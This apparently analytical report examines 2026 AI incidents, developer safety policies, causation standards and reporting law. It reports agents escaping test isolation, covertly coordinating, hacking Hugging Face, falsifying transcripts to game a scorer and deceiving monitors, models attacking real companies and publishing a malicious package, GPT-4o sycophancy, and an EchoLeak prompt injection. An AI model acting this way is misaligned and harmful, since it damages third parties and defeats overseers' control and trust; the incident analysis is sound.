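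Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. If experience can count as evidence that a model is safe, a bad incident should count as evidence that it isn't, and Anthropic's policy would be stronger if it required the company to say how.

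Google DeepMind's core commitments are to identify dangerous levels of ability, detect when models reach them, plan safeguards and involve outside parties where appropriate. On its *Frontier safety* page, the company commits to detection "throughout the model lifecycle", which could include evidence from use after release. But the core commitments do not mention incidents.

| | Is an incident evidence that a model crossed a threshold? | Does it force a reassessment? | Does it trigger disclosure? |
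|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | No specific rule, but it could count as "other evidence" | No rule | No rule in the policy, which leaves legal duties to separate documents |
| **OpenAI** | The Critical conditions for cybersecurity mention only ability | Not under those conditions, though OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack | The separate governance framework covers outside reporting |
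| **Google DeepMind** | Core commitments are silent, but detection continues after release | Core commitments are silent | Core commitments are silent |

### Acting early, and who checks the decision

Developers have good reason to set thresholds by ability, because a framework meant to prevent catastrophes fails if they wait for one to prove that a model is dangerous. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that a developer must evaluate risks "long before they become problems". The aviation industry could learn from small cockpit fires because small accidents are common and resemble large ones. But an engineered pandemic might have no smaller precedent to learn from, and a developer cannot recall a stolen model.

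Early action also assumes that developers can change how large the risk is. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how developers train and test a model and whether they are willing to hold it back, rather than being fixed. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

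The main objection is that a developer judges its own thresholds, often with no real event to check its judgement against. If it declares a model dangerous, adds safeguards, and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. If it wrongly decides that a dangerous model is safe, there may still be no harm because, by luck, nobody misuses it. In each case, an outsider would see only that no harm occurred. The developer also has a reason to prefer the answer that allows a release, since delays cost money and may let competitors get ahead.

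Developers also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in both April and July 2026, and it admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since the July revision, AI that greatly speeds up research no longer meets the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much, because the overall pace has not increased. This change is sensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but repeated revisions make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its standard.

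A developer's obligations after crossing a threshold can also change. Anthropic's 2025 policy required specific safeguards. Its 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but under the new policy a crossed threshold is a weaker guarantee of protection.

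Critics have similar concerns about the other two companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels but finds that the framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for generally not specifying how certain it must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed.

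Outsiders can check some of a model's abilities without waiting for harm. For example, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. Independent testers can also repeat many cyber tests on systems built for the purpose. Outside checking works less well for biological weapons, because nobody can responsibly let a test subject build and release one. Evaluators have to infer the danger from safer tasks, which leaves more to the developer's judgement.

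Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information important to judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders, board or oversight trust decide whether the missing information is that important. It is unclear whether November's announcement, which was based on expected future models, makes any current model subject to the requirement. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms, so the review could be a serious check if the company used it routinely.

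Real incidents could provide another check. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to work it had previously left out, and to test for behaviour that measuring ability alone would miss. A sensible rule would require developers to reassess a model's rating and safeguards after any serious incident, and to publish their reasons even if they changed neither. The rule would not help with a catastrophe that came without warning, so developers would still need thresholds that a model can cross before anyone is hurt.

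## When a test causes harm outside the test

Developers test dangerous abilities in closed environments to find hazards before they hurt anyone. In 2026, during tests of this kind, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Those organisations had not agreed to take part, and if a model copies a company's private data, the company is harmed just as much as it would be outside a test. Under the OECD's definitions, an event that harms a third party is an incident even if it starts in a test.

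People still disagree about which risk materialised. Some see an early loss of control over AI systems, while others see an ordinary security failure or a near miss for something much worse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. In each task, the model must break into a practice system and bring back a hidden piece of data. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards that its released products have, to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

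The test's designers had unintentionally included some tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and searched outside services for anything that might help them pass.

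Hugging Face suffered the most harm. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

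Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

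The two accounts differ slightly on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents trying to look up solutions, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any they had not obtained legitimately. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

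METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and was able to remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had to rely on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read most of the transcripts. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the agents under investigation coordinated on a large scale.

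OpenAI's earlier handling of the problem was outside METR's scope, but OpenAI's own timeline is unflattering. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later, within a week of the attack on Hugging Face.

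### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found in July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four occurred in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional organisation, and Anthropic told it in the prompt that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

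- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database of live data. Anthropic's September report adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
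- An unreleased research model broke into one company's online application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Meta's case also came from a test by Irregular. Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed its Muse Spark model exploited a weakness at another company, which Meta did not name. According to The Information, which first reported the story, the model also changed that company's internal system.

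Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three organisations during another Irregular test. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, told AFP that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases (AFP, *Google's Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords*, 2026). The model reportedly retrieved no information from the systems (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

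Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) links Irregular to OpenAI's troubles too, but OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test on its own infrastructure.

### How long disclosure took

| Case | When it happened | How the developer found out | When the public heard | Delay from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Its own security alert on 19 July, which it linked to Hugging Face the next day | 21 July | About 10 days |
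| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | A search of old test records on 23–24 July | 30 July | Up to four months |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | A set of records that the first search had missed, in August | 9 September | Seven to eight months |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular told it | 5 August, after a press report | Unknown |
| Google | May | Google discovered it in July | 18 September, after a press report | About four months |

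Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. When Anthropic contacted its victims on 27 July, the two it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic might not have looked for similar incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, whereas Google took roughly two months to confirm its own. Google made sure the three organisations knew, which matters more to them than a public statement. But other developers could have used a public warning to check their own tests, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's warning.

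The list may be incomplete. When The Record asked Irregular whether other companies had had the same problem, a spokesperson declined to give details.

### Harm done and harm avoided

People can disagree about whether a confirmed break-in caused harm. The OECD's monitor has two entries on the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property and a disruption of its operations, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that "no damage occurred". The first reading is more convincing if The Information's report is right, because somebody has to find and undo unauthorised changes. The Google case is harder to classify, because the model may have entered and left without taking or changing anything.

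The AIID's rule against recording failures that stay inside a test would not exclude any of these cases. Separate legal thresholds determine whether anyone had to report them. An attack that stopped at OpenAI's own network would have been harder to classify. The outage there in early July was damage outside the test environment, but the only company known to have been harmed was OpenAI, which was running the test.

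Because none of the harm was catastrophic, some people regard the incidents mainly as a warning. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Senator Blunt Rochester's office argues in a 2026 letter to Meta that the United States "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting standards for testing and containment.

The PyPI case best supports this view. Anyone could have installed the malicious package during the hour it was available. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which check new packages by installing them in isolation. So luck and PyPI's defences, rather than anything in the model, probably prevented much wider harm. The event was therefore both a near miss for a large attack and an incident for the company whose database the model entered.

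The term fits the Hugging Face case less well. The agents gained administrator-level control over part of a platform where many developers download models, and they could perhaps have done far more damage. The harm was limited partly by their narrow aim, which was to get help with a test. A model with a different aim might not have stopped there, and that hazard remains even after Hugging Face has repaired its servers.

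### The case for an ordinary security failure

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, the models were roughly following their developers' instructions to attack, and the developers failed to contain them. The remedy is the same discipline that security teams have practised for decades.

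The Irregular cases support this reading. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name without realising that it matched a real web domain, and left internet access on. Models from several developers then attacked that domain. When different models make the same mistake in the same test, the test is a likely cause. Irregular adds that such events occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. It concludes that the episode shows little about any particular model.

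That conclusion is too reassuring, because if most leading models can attack a stranger's website after a set-up mistake, the problem is more widespread than a fault in one model. Irregular also says it had given the models the internal addresses of their intended target, and that they stayed on it in the vast majority of runs.

Some cases did not depend on an accidental connection. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, but reports that in OpenAI's incident an agent found its own way onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

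Still, ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. OpenAI had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, which did not happen in June.

### What Anthropic learned about its models

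In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software through which a model acts. The models had called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic accepted that reasoning as sincere. In September it withdrew that judgement, and it now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly.

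Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from computer systems during the incident and showed them, one at a time and without the earlier conversation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, described the results as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

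This gap doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, because the copies had not seen the prompt in which Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Anyone who trusted that prompt would have had some reason to think a realistic website was fake.

In a second experiment, Anthropic reran the episode from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it still acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns, much as it had before. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour.

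The model did respond to plain statements. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went ahead with the original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns had followed. Anthropic suspects that the model continues mostly because it has already started.

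The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model stopped in the original run but kept going in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, and language models graded many of the results. But its September findings count against its earlier defence, which makes them more credible than findings that cleared the company would have been. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

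The same incident can involve both human error and misalignment. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Poor isolation explains how a model got outside the test, but not why it caused harm there. The distinction matters in practice because a model's bad reasoning can defeat a safeguard. Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also judged, from the model's reasoning, that everything was simulated.

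### Whether the developers lost control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In its extreme form, people never regain control, and nothing like that happened in 2026. A weaker form happened at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents worked for several days on a project that no human had given them. The project was directed against a company unrelated to their task, and the staff responsible for the agents did not know about it.

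This is more worrying because the agents also tampered with the records of their actions. METR found that they had researched how to alter these transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places. The falsifications were small, and the agents meant them to fool the scorer rather than the staff, but people use the same transcripts to find out what agents have done.

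Some evidence also counts against the most alarming interpretation. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. Some agents left the group after describing the attack in their reasoning as unethical. In its own cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI itself writes of the "possibility" of loss-of-control incidents, which suggests that it sees the Hugging Face attack as a warning of such incidents rather than as one of them.

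OpenAI's wording is too cautious for what its own report describes. A limited loss of control occurred at OpenAI and harmed another company, although permanent loss of control is still only a hazard. "Loss of control" describes Anthropic's cases less well because each involved a single agent still working on its assigned exercise, though nobody was watching closely enough to intervene.

In the Meta and Google cases, the public evidence supports the conclusion that a test was misconfigured, but it does not establish much else. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such events and investigate what drove the agents in the most serious ones. That would be useful in Google's case because the company's statement that Gemini "stopped" leaves open whether the model recognised that the targets were real, as Anthropic's research model did, or found nothing that helped with its task.

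## Deciding whether AI caused the harm

Nobody disputes that AI models carried out the break-ins of 2026. Causation is harder to establish when a person acted between the AI and the harm, for example when a doctor relied on a wrong AI analysis of a scan or a criminal used a chatbot to plan a theft. Incident databases, regulators and courts differ in what link they require between the AI system and the harm, and in how sure they have to be that it exists.

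### The standards in use

The AI Incident Database has the loosest standard. An AI system only has to be "implicated", meaning it played an important part in the events that led to the alleged harm, though not necessarily the main one. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the system, which is a version of the but-for test in law. The test applies to what the system failed to do as well as what it did. Deliberate misuse also counts, so a deepfake scam can qualify even if the software worked as designed.

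The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms the Act lists. The European Commission explained that phrase in *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025), which covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. Under the draft's but-for test, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it.

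In one of the Commission's examples of an indirect cause, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, and the patient is harmed. The system still counts as a cause, even though the doctor's decision comes between it and the injury. In another example, recruitment software discards well-qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest.

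Unlike the AIID, the Commission says indirect causes should count only if people used the system as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm that results from a user's unexpected error falls outside the definition.

"Directly or indirectly" describes the kind of causal link. The Act has a separate standard for how sure a provider must be before it reports, which is a "reasonable likelihood" of a link. That threshold is unclear. The draft guidance uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" in the same explanation, and a 30% chance could satisfy the first but not the second. The lower threshold makes more sense because the purpose is early warning, and a provider that waited until it was fairly certain would often report too late for anyone to prevent the next case.

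Courts apply the strictest standard. In an American civil case, the person suing generally has to prove that the AI more likely than not caused the harm, and the opponent can challenge every piece of evidence. The person suing must also show that the company broke a duty or sold a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

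| Body | Link required | How sure it must be | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system | A credible public source is enough | Editors |
| EU AI Act | The system led to the harm directly or indirectly | Reasonable likelihood | The provider, in the first instance |
| Civil court | The product or the company's conduct was a legal cause of the harm | More likely than not | A judge or jury |

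### Where the but-for question fails

The but-for test can give the wrong answer when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. Suppose the man with the nosebleeds had asked two chatbots whether he could take ibuprofen, and both had wrongly said yes. If he had asked only one of them, he would still have taken the pills. By the but-for test, neither chatbot caused his nosebleeds, although their advice was the only reason he took the drug.

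Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either alone would have destroyed. California's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. This test is vaguer, but it prevents each company from escaping responsibility by blaming the other.

Harm can also result from several causes acting together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to cause the flattery, though each had looked beneficial individually. If removing any one change would have prevented the problem, the but-for test counts them all as causes but doesn't show which mattered most. The test counts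 none of them as a cause if the problem would have remained after removing any single change.

It is also hard to say whether AI caused a harm when the person responsible would have found another means. A fraudster who clones a voice with one app could often have used another app or hired an actor. The AIID and the Commission partly avoid this problem by asking about the specific harm, such as this call to this victim with this recording. But the harm can be described too specifically. Almost anything that happens to a person in their last week changes the exact time or circumstances of their death, and it would be absurd to call all of it a cause.

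If a fraudster used an AI voice to steal from someone, AI helped cause that theft, even if he would otherwise have used an actor. It is best to consider the substitute separately, because it affects how much AI adds to fraud overall, which is a question about risk.

The answer also depends on what the system is compared with. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer about medicines, the comparison could be with no chatbot or with one that answered correctly. The Commission's test removes only the incident or malfunction, which suggests comparing the system with one that worked properly. The choice of comparison matters most for omissions. If the complaint is that a chatbot failed to end a dangerous conversation, investigators have to estimate what the user would have done if the conversation had ended, and no record can show that directly.

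### Labels for uncertain causes

For these reasons, some causal questions cannot be answered. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this and argues that it should not stop people from reporting incidents, just as similar uncertainty has not stopped them in aviation or computer security.

Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty about an incident. The Goals, Methods, and Failures classification scheme, used with the AI Incident Database (AIID), marks each technical cause of an incident as "known" or "potential". Annotators also save the passage they relied on and their reasons, so that others can revise the label when better evidence appears. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

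For the medicines chatbot, a saved conversation would make it "known" that the software gave the wrong answer, while bad training data might be only a "potential" reason. The scheme was designed to explain why a system failed, so it is poorly suited to cases where a criminal misuses a working system. But the two labels would be just as useful for describing the link between the system and the harm. Their main weakness is that "potential" can cover anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty.

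### Suicides linked to chatbots

Lawsuits over suicides show how hard it is to decide whether AI caused a harm. A suicide usually has several causes, and the person who could best explain it has died.

In 2024, a mother filed the first prominent suit, against Google and Character Technologies, which ran the companion app Character.AI. She alleged that her 14-year-old son became addicted to talking to the app's invented characters, that his mental health declined, and that he died by suicide less than a year after he started, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, but whether the app was a "product" remained undecided, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

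The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. These suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

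OpenAI replied that Raine's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company relied on his full chat history. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and cited terms that forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, 2025).

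The earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant, but the chatbot may still have made a difference. Many people who have such thoughts never act on them, and someone already at risk may be easier to harm. The 100 referrals support both sides. ChatGPT repeatedly offered better advice than the family's account suggests, but the conversations also went on while it responded to signs of danger many times.

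The argument about misuse is mainly about responsibility. If ChatGPT's answers contributed to a death, they did so whether or not the user broke the rules. The Commission's limit on foreseeable misuse would not obviously help OpenAI, because a company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore an age rule.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, which would subject OpenAI to stricter liability rules, or a service, as the company maintains.

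In one of the newer cases, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count doesn't show who raised the subject or how it affected him. The full conversations could settle who raised it, which is a large part of the family's allegation.

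Related cases have also left causation open. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar state case, because the state case might not resolve everything (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the company wins on those grounds, the court may never decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

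State governments have brought cases that depend less on individual deaths. Eight attorneys general filed suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and California's attorney general followed in November with a suit accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A state can generally win a deception claim by showing that a company misled the public, without proving what caused any particular death.

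The settlement with Character Technologies does not show whether its chatbot caused the harm, because a company can have good reasons to settle even if it is convinced that its chatbot changed nothing. Suppose its lawyers estimate a 20% chance of losing $50 million at a trial that would cost $5 million to fight. The trial would cost $15 million on average, so settling for $10 million would save money. A family may accept the money because it cannot face years in court. A settlement can also end the exchange of evidence before the most useful records become public. The AIID therefore still calls the wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission.

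The public evidence is enough to include these deaths in an incident database, because the families make specific and credible claims about what the chatbots wrote. But researchers who count them should not say a court has found that AI caused them. Population figures on distressed users also cannot show whether AI caused a particular death.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Deliberate misuse raises a different problem, because a person intended the harm and AI was one of the tools. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

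The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking into it.

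Security specialists soon questioned this account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that the techniques were standard and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have reached them.

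Anthropic's report had already conceded that the attackers relied mostly on widely available tools, but argued that what was new was how much of the operation they had automated. It also noted that Claude sometimes overstated its results or made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the attackers had put a lot of human effort into building the system that directed Claude. Anthropic also corrected an early claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

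Anthropic's answer about the missing indicators was less satisfying. It had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could check its findings against the victims' records. But other researchers had to rely on the company's account, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as capable and its monitoring as effective.

Tentler's doubt about what models can do now looks mistaken, since AI agents broke into real companies in 2026 without anyone directing each step. But later models' abilities are not evidence of what Claude did in September 2025.

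Even if the figure of 80% to 90% is accurate, it measures the AI's share of the work, not whether the AI caused the harm. A person who chooses the target and approves the break-in may make only a few decisions, but the attack can't happen without those decisions. Similarly, an AI system that did only a tenth of the work might have done the one part the attackers could not do themselves.

The but-for question gives a clearer result. The intrusions that Anthropic describes ran through Claude, so they would not have happened in much the same way without it, which meets the AIID's standard. The group might well have broken into some of the same organisations by other means, as state hackers did for decades before they had AI agents. Claude most plausibly changed how many targets a small team could attack at once. The campaign was therefore an AI incident, but the public evidence does not establish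 how much espionage AI added.

### What an investigator needs

Most of these disputes are about facts that somebody has on record. Ezell and colleagues describe which records would help when an AI agent causes harm. They divide the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled these, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an important instruction. The term "cognitive" describes the visible mistake and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

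| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts and the system's replies | What the user asked for and who first raised a subject |
| The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Whether the developer's own instructions encouraged the behaviour |
| Web pages, emails and other outside content | Whether hidden instructions misled the agent |
| The model's written reasoning and its actions | Where a mistake entered the process |
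| Logs from filters and other surrounding software | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| The exact version, settings and history of changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Details of the tools and their errors | What the agent was able to do, and whether a tool misled it |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need such records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices described what could happen, but not why the assistant complied. It might have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or recognized the text as malicious and complied anyway. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's documentation to tell which is correct. Even then, a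 model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output.

Investigators who have the same version and settings can also rerun the system and change one thing at a time, as Anthropic did after Mythos 5 published its malicious package. This comes close to answering the but-for question by experiment. In the suicide cases, it could show whether an earlier version of ChatGPT, or one with a different system prompt, would have replied differently, but not how the person would have responded to that reply.

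Databases built on news reports rarely have any of this material. Developers have most of it, but they have little incentive to publish findings that count against them, and the records contain private conversations. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that incident reports include edited logs, and that developers keep the full versions for investigators who ask.

Courts can order AI companies to hand over evidence. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Under the EU AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance treats software updates and changes to log files as possible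 breaches of this rule.

These powers are useless if the records no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some business customers to store nothing by default. A family that learns of a chatbot's role three months after a death could easily be too late to get the records. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation may be needed, and setting a longer initial period where harm is more likely or could be more severe.

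## Legal thresholds for reporting serious incidents

The law requires an AI developer to report an event only if it meets a statutory definition, and the statutes' thresholds are much higher than those of the incident databases. The attack on Hugging Face appears to be the most serious of OpenAI's known safety incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But California officials said it fell below the state's threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report.

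The main reporting laws in force for the most capable models in Europe and the United States in late 2026 are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only the EU and China had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

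### The EU's four harms

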